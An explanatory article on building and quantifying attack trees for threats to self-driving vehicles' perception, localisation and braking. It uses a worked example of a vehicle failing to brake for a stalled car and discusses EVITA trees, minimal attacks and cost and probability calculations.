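# Using attack trees to analyse threats to the perception and control systems of autonomous vehicles

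## What is an attack tree, and what must it cover in a self-driving vehicle?

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it. Analysts have drawn such trees for voting systems, industrial plants and vehicle communications. In a self-driving vehicle, the target is the software that builds a description of the road from sensor data, chooses a path and speed, and operates the steering, throttle and brakes. An attacker who misleads or bypasses this software may be able to cause a crash. The tree sets out the ways to do this and what each requires.

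Attack trees grew out of safety engineering. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) dates their ancestor, the fault tree, to 1961, when engineers at Bell Labs used it to study ballistic missiles. Thirty years later, a researcher named Weiss adapted the idea to computer security. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), the name "attack tree" first appeared in a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues, though people often credit Bruce Schneier, a security specialist whose magazine article came out a year later.

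### Opening a safe

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, took the example of someone who wants to open a safe. In outline, the tree runs as follows:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Threaten the owner
      - Blackmail the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to the owner's conversation
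        - Get the owner to say the combination
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it opens easily later

Opening the safe is the root, the attacker's overall goal at the top of the tree. It is also an OR node, which the attacker reaches if any one of the steps below it succeeds. Eavesdropping is an AND node, which the attacker reaches only if all the steps below it succeed. The attacker must listen in, and the owner must say the combination. A leaf is a step that the tree does not break down further. Cutting the safe open is a leaf here, though an analyst with a particular safe in mind might split it into obtaining the tools and getting an hour alone in the room. Analysts usually stop splitting a step when it is simple enough to judge by itself.

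Schneier then marked each leaf possible or impossible and worked upwards. An OR node is possible if at least one node directly below it is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. With his illustrative marks, two attacks were possible: cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Each is a minimal attack, meaning a set of leaves that achieves the root but would fail if the attacker omitted any one of them. If both steps of eavesdropping were possible, they would form a minimal attack with two leaves. Budde and colleagues point out that the minimal attacks determine every combination of steps that works, because in a basic tree an extra step never makes an attack fail.

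Schneier argued that calling something "secure" means little without saying from whom and for how long. With a tree, the analyst can compare the steps of each attack with a particular attacker's money, skill and willingness to take risks, and may be able to rule out whole branches. For example, he thought bored graduate students seldom resort to blackmail. The defender can also use the tree to estimate the effect of a countermeasure. In one version of his safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. Raising the salary of the person who knows the combination might increase the bribe needed to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, presumably because threats would then be cheaper than bribery.

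His second example was PGP, an e-mail encryption program whose users worried about the length of their encryption keys. The tree contained much easier attacks than breaking the encryption, such as recording what the victim types. He also expected analysts to reuse one another's work. A finished tree for PGP can become part of a larger tree, and the analyst building the larger tree needs only the value at the root of the PGP tree. Such reuse is attractive for a vehicle because few people understand both laser sensors and brake controllers.

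Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, a handbook for software designers, makes a more modest case for attack trees, as one of several ways to find and organise threats. He advises putting an attacker's goal or a high-impact action at the root and building the tree from OR nodes. This structure suits a vehicle less well than a building with many doors, because several sensors cover the same stretch of road and an attacker may have to deceive all of them, which requires an AND node.

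Fault trees and attack graphs look similar to attack trees. A fault tree has the same structure as a basic attack tree, but its leaves are accidental failures, such as a rusted hinge. The arithmetic also differs, because failures happen by chance while an attacker picks the most promising route. An attack graph describes the states a system can be in and the transitions between them. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, define it as the set of all sequences of states in which the attacker succeeds, so each path through the graph gives the steps of one attack in order.

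### One obstacle, from the road to the brakes

Suppose a car has broken down in the lane ahead of a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle's camera records an image of the car. Its lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Its radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. The perception software turns this sensor data into a description of the road and objects around the vehicle. It is designed on the assumption that the signals reaching the sensors came from real objects.

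Perception detects objects, tracks them over time and usually combines the sensors' data into one estimate of the surroundings, a process known as sensor fusion. The output resembles a list of objects, with entries such as "one car, stationary, 60 metres ahead, in this lane". In a conventional design, the later stages work from this list and never go back to the image. They depend on every listed object being real and on no object being missing, and the second is harder to check.

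Localisation estimates the vehicle's own position and heading using satellite signals, motion sensors and comparison of the surroundings with a detailed map. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, that self-driving cars need lane-level position accuracy and rely heavily on sensor fusion to get it. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, localisation feeds both perception and planning, and neither has an independent position to check it against. If the estimate puts a correctly positioned vehicle a metre too far to the left, the vehicle will steer right to compensate.

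The next stage is prediction, which estimates where the other road users are going. Planning then chooses a path and speed from the outputs of perception and localisation. The documentation for an early version of Apollo, another open-source system, lists the inputs to planning: the predicted obstacles, the state of the traffic lights, the route, the vehicle's own location and its mechanical status. Planning in that version does not read perception's obstacle list directly, because the prediction output already contains it, so it accepts the forecast along with the object, without checking it. If the forecast shows the broken-down car pulling away in a second, planning's inputs give no reason to slow down.

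Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. It does not check that the path is clear, so it would follow a path through the broken-down car as accurately as one around it. The brakes act on the commands they receive without checking that control sent them.

This chain can fail without any attacker. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It kept tracking her but did not predict her path correctly. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained. The system was designed not to use emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. That was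 left to the human operator, who had been looking down. The sensors detected her, but the system failed in classification, in prediction and in the design decision about when the software could brake. A tree about failure to brake needs branches for all three, as well as for failure to detect an obstacle.

The division into stages is a simplification, and it is becoming outdated. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label shared with the later survey by Zhang and colleagues) that industry overwhelmingly used modular designs. End-to-end models, in which neural networks go from sensor data to driving decisions, served only for demonstrations. Learned planning has since moved into ordinary driving software. Autoware's *Architecture design* describes a version 2.0 with AI planning alongside rule-based planning. Generators propose trajectories,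 and a selector checks them and picks one, although the selector does not yet run in the first release. *AD²* (2026) examines end-to-end systems whose perception and planning parts exchange internal features instead of a list of objects. These features are numbers with no set meaning for a human reader. An analyst can still write "perception omits the car" in a tree for such a system, but it is much less clear where in the software to look for the omission.

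### Attacks from outside and from inside

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model produce the wrong output. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) explains that such inputs exploit models' sensitivity to small changes in an image's pixels. Printed posters and altered signs can produce the same effect through a real camera. The error occurs in the model, since the camera records the poster accurately.

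Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, such as forged satellite signals or laser pulses that imitate a lidar's own returns. Because the measurement itself is false, even a perfect model would go wrong. Defences therefore need to address both kinds of attack. Better training may help a model handle a misleading poster, but it will not recover the vehicle's true position from a forged signal. Checking the timing of laser returns does not protect against posters. An attacker can also combine the techniques. Zhang and colleagues note that corrupting a sensor's readings can help set up an adversarial example.

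In these forms, both kinds of attack come from outside the vehicle. The attacker places an object, light or a radio signal where the vehicle will encounter it, and needs no access to its computers. Attacks inside the vehicle's network require access to the vehicle itself, its wireless connections or a company that supplies its software. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, list injected steering and braking commands, malicious code in the core of the operating system and tampered machine-learning models. An attacker with this access can skip most of the chain. For example, tampering with the brake command can prevent the vehicle from braking even when perception has correctly described the broken-down car and planning has decided to stop. Messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment don't fit neatly into either category, since they arrive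 by radio but enter the software as data.

A tree for a self-driving vehicle has to cover both sides, but published research covers them unevenly. More than 86% of the work in the 53 papers that Shen and colleagues collected targeted perception, and none targeted prediction or planning. The later survey by Zhang and colleagues includes attacks on prediction and planning but leaves out network attacks and end-to-end driving. An analyst who fills in the leaves from the literature will therefore get a detailed branch for cameras and lidar and thin branches elsewhere. The thin branches reflect a lack of research at least as much as the difficulty of attacking those parts of the vehicle.

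### Why a list of vulnerabilities is not enough

Sheyner and Wing argued that serious holes in computer networks arise from the way local weaknesses interact, so the simpler approach of listing each component's known weaknesses and repairing the worst first is rarely enough. The same is true of vehicles, where most single errors cause no harm. If the camera software misses an obstacle far ahead, the vehicle may have time to detect it later and brake. If the software misses the obstacle in only a few frames, tracking can fill in the missing detections.

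Shen and colleagues tested attacks on camera-based stop sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that the results for the component and for the whole driving system were quite different and often contradicted each other. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still fail to change what the vehicle did once tracking, planning and control were running. A list of threats would rank such an attack near the top, whereas an attack tree shows misdetection as one step under an AND node, alongside others such as keeping the error going for long enough and causing it when the vehicle is too close to stop.

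A list can also understate a weakness. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) observes that quite different attacks produce the same few errors in perception's output, namely false objects, missed objects and objects in the wrong place. A planner that doesn't check for missed objects is therefore a weak step in every attack that can cause them, and fixing it might make all those attacks less effective. Lidar often serves localisation as well as perception, so "attacker spoofs the lidar" belongs under two branches. Strictly speaking, a diagram with such shared parts is not a tree. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) notes that attack trees are, despite the name, directed acyclic graphs, in which a part can have several parents but no path leads back to its own start.

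When one attack step serves several branches of the tree, treating it as separate steps distorts the analysis most under an AND node, where the attacker must complete every branch. For example, to hide an obstacle from a vehicle that combines camera and lidar, an attacker has to defeat both sensors. The survey by Zhang and colleagues includes attacks in which a single physical object evades both. An analyst who draws these as two separate leaves, each with its own difficulty, will conclude that the attack is much harder than it is.

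## How is an attack on a vehicle broken down into steps?

An analyst builds an attack tree from the top down, asking what would be enough to achieve the attacker's goal and then asking the same about each answer. In the earlier example of the stationary, broken-down car, the root of the tree is that the self-driving vehicle does not brake in time.

To put a number on "in time", suppose the vehicle travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It then needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If perception first reports the car at 60 metres, the vehicle can travel another 35 metres, which takes 1.75 seconds, before it has to brake. The braking point is the place where 25 metres remain. These figures are illustrative and ignore the short time that brakes take to build up pressure.

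### Four ways past the braking point

An attacker can try to stop the perception system from listing the car as an object. The example assumes that the vehicle brakes if either its camera or its lidar detects the car, and that it never brakes on radar alone. The attacker therefore has to hide the car from both the camera (H1) and the lidar (H2), so the two steps are joined by an AND node. Real sensor fusion may work differently.

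An attacker can also let the perception system detect the car but delay the output (L), for instance with an input that takes the software far longer than usual to process. A delay of more than 1.75 seconds is enough by itself.

The other two ways start inside the vehicle. An attacker who has entered the internal network (N) can shift the position that localisation reports (P), so that planning believes the vehicle is further from the car than it is. Alternatively, the attacker can leave perception and planning alone and suppress the brake command (B) before it reaches the brakes. The whole tree looks like this:

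- The vehicle does not brake in time for the stationary car (OR)
  - The car goes undetected (AND)
    - H1: hide the car from the camera
    - H2: hide the car from the lidar
  - L: delay perception's output past the braking point
  - The vehicle misjudges the distance (AND)
    - N: enter the internal network
    - P: shift the reported position
  - The brakes do not receive the command (AND)
    - N: enter the internal network
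    - B: suppress the brake command

### The four minimal attacks

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, translate a tree into a logical formula, which for the braking tree is

(H1 and H2) or L or (N and P) or (N and B).

The brackets and L each give one minimal attack: {H1, H2}, {L}, {N, P} and {N, B}. None of them contains an unnecessary step. If the attacker hides the car from the camera only, the lidar still reports it. Entering the network (N) achieves nothing on its own, and in this tree neither P nor B works without it.

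Six leaves can be combined in 64 ways, including the one in which the attacker does nothing. Of these combinations, 49 reach the root. Each of the 49 contains at least one of the four minimal attacks, so the analyst can work with those four.

Suppose the manufacturer keeps attackers out of the internal network. Blocking N removes both {N, P} and {N, B}, whereas protecting the position data alone would remove only {N, P}, so N is an attractive place to spend money. But the attacker can still reach the root through {H1, H2} or {L}, neither of which involves the network. To close off the root, the defender has to break all four minimal attacks, which means blocking at least three leaves: L, N and either H1 or H2.

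### Where to start and where to stop

The root of the tree describes what happens on the road. Had the analyst started with "the camera misses the car", the tree would have listed ways to fool a camera but left out whether the lidar would have stopped the vehicle anyway. Zhang and colleagues draw diagrams of how errors spread through a vehicle, recording how long each error lasts and how close to the vehicle it takes effect. If an attack works in fewer than 90% of camera or lidar frames, they rate its continuity no higher than medium, although object tracking may then fill in the gaps and help the attacker. In these diagrams, an error leads to a collision only if it takes effect close to the vehicle.

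A root can also be too broad. "Cause a crash" would need further branches for sudden braking, wrong steering and many other causes. An analyst who wants that larger tree can build the braking tree first and attach it as one branch.

It is harder to know when to stop splitting goals into smaller ones. Kordy and colleagues describe this splitting, called refinement, as worthwhile as long as the new nodes add useful information. The European research project EVITA, which studied the security of vehicle networks, had a more practical rule. According to *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, by Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues, the project stopped extending a branch once analysts could estimate the effort a successful attack would take.

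For N, an attacker might enter the network through the diagnostic connector, a wireless unit or a tampered software update. If the analyst adds these routes as three leaves under an OR node, the two minimal attacks that use N become six, and the total rises from four to eight. This is worth doing if the routes differ a lot in difficulty or if different teams defend them, but otherwise it only makes the tree longer.

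Adding detail to a tree does not make it more accurate. According to *Attack Trees in Isabelle*, a 2018 paper on checking trees with proof software, a detailed attack may be impossible even if the abstract one is possible, and vice versa. An analyst who writes "enter through the wireless unit" still needs evidence that messages can get from that unit to the network that carries brake commands.

### Do the steps add up?

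*Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) presents a way to compare each node with the steps below it. In its example, an attacker wants to reach a safe in a building without being caught on camera. The tree lists two routes, one through a window and one through two locked doors. If the building also has an open window in the roof, both listed routes still work, but the tree is incomplete.

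Audinot and colleagues distinguish two properties that a node can have. A node has the Under-Match property if every way of carrying out the steps below it achieves the node's goal. Someone looking for a working attack needs this property, since otherwise the tree may contain attacks that fail. A node has the Over-Match property if the steps below it include every way of achieving the goal. This matters when choosing defences, because an attacker may use a route that the tree omits. Audinot and colleagues think that a hand-made tree will rarely have both properties at every node. Experts tend to start from example scenarios, which ensures only that some attacks in the tree are real.

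The braking tree has problems with both. One branch combines N, entering the network, with P, shifting the reported position. If perception uses the same false position to place the broken-down car on the map, the car and the vehicle shift together on the map, so the distance between them stays correct. N and P are then not sufficient, and the analyst has to add a condition or delete the branch.

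The list under the root is also incomplete. It has no branch for errors in classification or prediction, such as those in the Tempe crash. An attacker who could cause such errors might reach the root without using any of the six leaves. The example omits these attacks to stay small, so blocking every attack in it would not prove that the vehicle always brakes.

Short labels are part of the problem. A shift of ten centimetres fits "shift the reported position" but would hardly affect braking. Audinot and colleagues replace such labels with a starting state and an end state. For P, the starting state could be a vehicle 60 metres from the car with a correct position estimate. In the end state, the vehicle would be less than 25 metres away while the planning software still calculated that the car had room to stop. With a finite model of the system, software can then check the node. They show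 that this is manageable for OR nodes, but that checking whether the steps of an AND node are sufficient can become intractable as the model grows.

### Two drawings of the same tree

Two analysts may well draw the same attacks differently. To decide when two trees mean the same, someone first has to define what a tree means. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, did so in 2005: a tree stands for a set of attacks, and each attack is a collection of leaves. Their definition works upwards from the leaves. In terms of AND and OR nodes, it amounts to three rules:

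- A leaf stands for one attack, which consists of that leaf alone.
- An OR node stands for all the attacks of the nodes directly below it, put together in one set.
- An AND node stands for every attack that results from taking one attack from each node directly below it and merging them.

Applied to the braking tree, these rules give {H1, H2}, {L}, {N, P} and {N, B}, the same four attacks as before. Now suppose a second analyst groups the attacks by where the attacker is:

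- The vehicle does not brake in time for the stationary car (OR)
  - Attack from outside (OR)
    - Hide the car from both sensors (AND)
      - H1: hide the car from the camera
      - H2: hide the car from the lidar
    - L: delay perception's output past the braking point
  - Attack from inside (AND)
    - N: enter the internal network
    - Interfere with the data (OR)
      - P: shift the reported position
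      - B: suppress the brake command

Here N appears only once. The node "interfere with the data" stands for {P} and {B}. The AND node above it merges N with each, which gives {N, P} and {N, B}. The outside attacks are the same as before, so the two trees have the same meaning, although their shapes and intermediate goals differ.

Mauw and Oostdijk also found two rules for turning one drawing into another. If a step under an AND node can be achieved in only one way, the analyst may delete that step and move its parts up a level. If it can be achieved in several ways, the analyst may split the attack into one version for each. Applying the second rule to "attack from inside" produces the two separate network branches of the first drawing. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that two trees have the same meaning exactly when one can be turned into the other using these rules in either direction. Applying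 the rules enough times reduces any tree to a plain list of its attacks.

Mauw and Oostdijk regard the shape of a tree as a by-product of how the analyst worked. That is right mathematically, but the shape affects what readers notice. The first drawing suits an engineer who wants to see everything that can go wrong with the brake command. The second makes it much easier to see that one defence at N would stop both attacks from inside.

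### When two branches share a step

N appears twice in the first drawing. The analyst could instead draw it once, with lines to both AND nodes that depend on it. N would then have two parents, so the diagram would be a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree. Similarly, full control of the head unit (the computer behind the dashboard display) appears twice in EVITA's tree for unauthorised braking, in which the attacker makes a vehicle brake without cause.

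Before merging two leaves, the analyst must confirm that they are the same step. Many vehicles have several internal networks with restricted connections between them. If position data and brake commands travel on separate networks, breaking into one may not give access to the other. N should then be split into two leaves, and blocking one of them would remove only one minimal attack.

Sharing has a larger effect when both uses of the step fall under an AND node. In an example from *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025), an intruder has to pass a turnstile and then a secured door to enter an office. A forged badge would open either. The intruder could also distract the guard at the turnstile, or follow an employee through the door. If the same badge works for both, there are two minimal attacks: forge a badge, or distract the guard and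 follow an employee. If each barrier needs its own badge, there are four, each with two steps. Whether the badge is shared also affects the cost of the cheapest attack. Mauw and Oostdijk allow a step to occur more than once in an attack, so their notation can record that the intruder forges two badges. This distinction doesn't matter in the braking tree, because no single attack uses N twice.

### Order and timing

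A plain AND node does not specify an order. This is fine for H1 and H2, but the attacker has to be inside the network before suppressing a brake command. Analysts show this required order with a sequential AND node, often abbreviated to SAND. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define it strictly, so that each step must finish before the next starts.

*Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) describes an attacker who wants full control of a file server. On one route, the attacker must obtain an ordinary user's rights before exploiting a flaw on the machine. On the other, the attacker can exploit flaws in two pieces of software in any order. Under Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, which ignores order, each route is just a collection of steps. Jhawar and colleagues therefore represent each attack as a small graph with arrows for the steps, placed end to end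 if they are ordered and side by side if they are not. For the braking tree, N followed by B would be two arrows end to end.

An ordered AND node shows the order of the steps but not when each must happen or how long it must last. An attacker might enter the network weeks before the vehicle meets the broken-down car, but suppressing the brake command works only within a short window. With the figures above, the attacker has to start by the time the vehicle would otherwise brake and continue until fewer than 25 metres remain. If planning first requests full braking at 60 metres, the attack has to last more than 1.75 seconds. If the command gets through after one second, the vehicle still has 40 metres and stops safely. The window can be written into the leaf, as in "suppress the brake command from the first request until fewer than 25 metres remain", or the tree can include an explicit clock.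 Jhawar and colleagues describe earlier work by Arnold and colleagues that calculates the probability of a successful attack within a given time.

Hiding the car from both sensors raises a different timing problem, because the two steps have to overlap. An attacker who hides the car from the camera for one second and from the lidar for the next has completed both H1 and H2, yet at every moment one of the sensors could see the car. An ordered AND node would make this worse, because it requires the first step to end before the second begins. Both leaves therefore need the same time window in their labels.

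### Adding defences

An attack–defence tree also has nodes for the defender. A defence node attaches to the attack step it is meant to stop, and may have the attacker's response below it. For example, the manufacturer could protect N with a gateway that rejects messages without a valid cryptographic key, and the attacker could respond by stealing a key (K). The minimal attacks {N, P} and {N, B} then become {N, K, P} and {N, K, B}. The earlier calculation deleted N, which assumes that the defence never fails. Defence nodes are useful mainly when that assumption is in doubt.

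### The layers of the EVITA trees

*Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, 2009) presents the vehicle attack trees from EVITA, whose partners included BMW, Bosch and Continental. Every tree has the same layers. The top layer is the attack goal, which brings the attacker some benefit. The next layer contains attack objectives, which harm someone, so analysts judge severity here. Each objective has one or more attack methods below it. The bottom layer contains asset attacks, which target particular components or connections, and analysts estimate difficulty here. Extra nodes can go between a method and its asset attacks if needed.

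One of the trees concerns attacks on active braking, a function that brakes when another vehicle sends an emergency warning and the vehicle's own sensors confirm the danger. Its lower three layers are as follows:

| Objective | Method | Asset attacks (any one is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay active braking | Delay the computation | Overload the chassis safety controller; overload the communications unit |
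| | Delay the data | Jam the wireless link; jam the main internal network; jam the chassis safety network |
| Prevent active braking | Prevent the computation | Overload the chassis safety controller; corrupt its code or data; overload the communications unit |
| | Prevent the data from arriving | Jam the wireless link; jam the main internal network; jam the chassis safety network |
| | Force the brake controller into a fallback mode | Disable the wheel-slip and stability sensors; jam the chassis safety network |
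| Degrade active braking | Manipulate information about the surroundings | Corrupt the sensors that observe the surroundings; create false conditions around them; insert false data on the chassis safety network |

The table lists sixteen asset attacks, but only ten are distinct. Jamming the chassis safety network appears three times, so preventing it would remove an option from three methods. Ruddle and colleagues use this repetition to help decide which defences to build first. They call the choice of defences "cutting branches".

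This tree divides every method into alternatives, so every minimal attack has a single step. In the running example, three of the four minimal attacks need two steps. Some of the difference comes from the vehicle, since hiding an obstacle from two sensors requires an AND node. Some also comes from where the analysts stopped breaking attacks into smaller steps. To jam an internal network, an attacker presumably has to reach it first, and the running example counts that as a separate step.

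The fixed layers also help analysts find gaps. The root of the running example sits at about the level of an EVITA objective and covers both delayed and prevented braking, but the tree has no branch for degraded braking, in which the vehicle brakes promptly but too weakly. If an attacker reduced the braking from 8 to 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need about 67 metres to stop and would hit the stationary car even if it started to brake 60 metres away. An analyst could add degraded braking as a fifth branch, or change the root to "the vehicle does not stop before the stationary car".

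Ruddle and colleagues did not expect the loss of active braking to create an additional safety hazard, because they assumed that the driver would brake by hand. They were more concerned about the manufacturer's reputation. That assumption about the driver does not hold in a self-driving vehicle with nobody watching the road. An analyst can reuse many of the asset attacks from 2009 but has to reassess the harm at the top of the tree.

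## How are cost and chance of success calculated from a tree?

Analysts calculate a tree's values from the bottom up. They assign a value to every leaf, then combine the values at each node above until they have a single value at the root. Schneier did this with "possible" and "impossible" and then with costs, and the same procedure works for time, skill and some kinds of probability.

Each leaf of the braking tree needs two numbers, the step's cost to the attacker in thousands of dollars and its probability of success. The values below are fictitious. In a real analysis, they would come from expert ratings or tests, or from measured error rates where the step targets a neural network.

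| Leaf | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| H1: hide the car from the camera | 2 | 0.5 |
| H2: hide the car from the lidar | 10 | 0.2 |
| L: delay perception's output | 5 | 0.08 |
| N: enter the internal network | 20 | 0.05 |
| P: shift the reported position | 3 | 0.8 |
| B: suppress the brake command | 4 | 0.5 |

### Working up from the leaves

The analyst adds the costs of the steps at an AND node, because the attacker must complete all of them, and takes the lowest cost at an OR node, where the attacker can choose. To find the chance of success of the most likely attack, the analyst multiplies the chances at an AND node, which assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, and takes the highest chance at an OR node.

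| Node | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The car goes undetected (H1 and H2) | 2 + 10 = 12 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Perception's output is late (L) | 5 | 0.08 |
| The vehicle misjudges the distance (N and P) | 20 + 3 = 23 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| The brakes do not receive the command (N and B) | 20 + 4 = 24 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| Root: the vehicle does not brake in time | lowest: 5 | highest: 0.10 |

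The cheapest attack is {L}, at $5,000. The attack most likely to succeed is {H1, H2}, with a probability of 0.10, and it costs more than twice as much.

Other quantities, such as preparation time, require other pairs of operations. If H1 takes 4 days to prepare and H2 takes 15, two people working in parallel need 15 days, the longer of the two times, while one person working alone needs 19.

| Quantity | At an AND node | At an OR node |
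|---|---|---|
| Cheapest attack | sum | minimum |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | maximum | minimum |
| Shortest time, one step after another | sum | minimum |
| Lowest skill that is enough | maximum | minimum |
| Likeliest single attack | product | maximum |

Some trees include both steps that can run in parallel and steps that must happen in order. A team can prepare H1 and H2 at the same time, but N has to come before B. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues therefore introduce a third operation for AND nodes with a fixed order. It adds the times of the steps under those nodes, while steps under other AND nodes run in parallel.

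### When the method gives the right answer

Each pair in the table forms what mathematicians call a semiring: a set of values with two operations that obey certain laws. Both operations must give the same result whatever the order and grouping of the values. The AND operation must also distribute over the OR operation. For costs, this means that adding a number to the smaller of two costs gives the same result as adding it to both and then taking the smaller:

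20 + min(3, 4) = min(20 + 3, 20 + 4) = 23

These are the two drawings of the braking tree. On the left, N appears once, above a choice between P and B. On the right, N appears in two separate branches. If the two sides could differ, the cheapest attack would depend on how the analyst drew the tree.

Mauw and Oostdijk proved that, for trees as they define them, these laws are enough to ensure that the bottom-up value equals the value an analyst would get by listing every attack, evaluating each one and comparing the results. The bottom-up method can take far less computation because it visits each node once, whereas the number of attacks can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. According to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), most later research on calculating values from attack trees has followed their approach.

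Mauw and Oostdijk also give the cost of defending against every attack as an example that breaks the laws. The defender can stop an AND node by blocking whichever step is cheapest to block, so the operation is the minimum. Stopping an OR node means blocking every alternative, so the costs are added. Suppose that blocking N costs 6, and blocking P or B costs 4 each. The drawing with N at one place gives min(6, 4 + 4) = 6, which is correct. The drawing with N in two branches gives min(6, 4) + min(6, 4) = 8, which is too high because it adds the cheapest defence for each branch, although blocking N would stop both for 6.

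### The chance that at least one branch works

The 0.10 at the root is the chance for an attacker who picks the best attack and tries nothing else. An attacker with enough money might try everything. The chance that at least one branch succeeds is then 1 minus the chance that they all fail. Treating the four branches as independent gives:

- Chance that all four fail: 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.96 × 0.975 ≈ 0.775
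- Chance that at least one succeeds: 1 − 0.775 = 0.225

This is too high. The two network branches both depend on N, so if the attacker fails to enter the network, both fail together. The calculation has in effect given the attacker two separate attempts at N. Counting N once gives:

- Chance that P or B works, once inside: 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90
- Chance that the attacker gets inside and one of them works: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045
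- Chance that all the branches fail: 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.955 ≈ 0.791
- Chance that at least one succeeds: 1 − 0.791 = 0.209

The difference is small here only because N is unlikely to succeed. If N had a 0.5 chance of success, the combined chance for the network branches would be 0.55 by the first method and 0.45 by the second.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out that this total chance does not fit the semiring scheme. It depends on every successful combination of steps, including those that contain unnecessary steps, and on the chance that the remaining steps fail. An analyst can still calculate it from the bottom up if the leaves are independent and each appears only once, as in the second drawing of the braking tree. The first drawing gives 0.225.

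Independence is a strong assumption. The probabilistic model in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) assumes that steps succeed independently and that the attacker tries each step only once, starts them all at the same time, and pays for them in advance, even those that fail. A patient attacker would spend less by trying N first and giving up if it failed, because they would then have to pay for P or B in only one attempt out of twenty.

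Hiding the car from both sensors is more worrying, since a single object can sometimes evade camera and lidar together. If every object that fooled the lidar also fooled the camera, the chance for {H1, H2} would be 0.2, double the figure in the table. No calculation can correct this, because the leaves don't include how often the two attacks succeed together.

### A shared leaf under an AND node

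Drawing N twice did not affect the cheapest attack, because no minimal attack uses N twice. The office example from Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg is different. There, a forged badge opens both the turnstile and the door, and costs $100. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, and following an employee through the door costs $80. The bottom-up method gives:

min(30, 100) + min(100, 80) = $110

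But one forged badge opens both barriers for $100. The method discards the badge at the turnstile, where distracting the guard is cheaper, before reaching the node where the badge would have saved money.

Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg treat both answers as legitimate. If each barrier needs its own badge, $110 is right, but the drawing alone may not show whether it does. *An ontological lens on attack trees* notes disagreement in the literature about whether a leaf stands for an action or a subgoal. This could well matter here, because an intruder may have to repeat the action "forge a badge" but needs to reach the subgoal "have a working badge" only once.

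Their 2025 framework makes the choice explicit. To define a measure, the analyst specifies the operations at AND and OR nodes and also how to handle two parts of the tree that depend on each other. If the parts are separate, it is enough to pass up one number for each: 30 for the turnstile and 80 for the door. If they share a badge, the analyst passes up four numbers for the pair:

- Neither barrier: $0
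- The door only: $80
- The turnstile only: $30
- Both barriers: $100

The AND node above uses the last number, so the cost is $100. The same method works for probabilities. For the two network branches of the braking tree, the four probabilities are 0.955 for neither branch, 0.02 for P's branch only, 0.005 for B's branch only and 0.02 for both. The last three add up to 0.045, as before.

This framework unifies measures that previously needed separate theories, including the failure probability of a fault tree. A few measures still don't fit, such as the mean time an attacker needs to compromise a system. The framework is also not yet fast, because the list of numbers doubles with every additional part the analyst has to track jointly. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg leave efficient algorithms to future work.

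The bottom-up method stays correct for some measures, however many branches share a leaf. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved this for the lowest skill that is enough for an attack and for the shortest attack time when steps run in parallel. The skill calculation uses only minimum and maximum, and the maximum of a number with itself is the same number, so counting a shared leaf more than once doesn't affect the result.

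### Why no fast method is known for every tree

Costs and chances are hard to calculate when branches of the tree share leaves. Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, proved that finding a successful attack with the fewest steps is NP-hard for such trees. This means that a fast method for every such tree could also be used to solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

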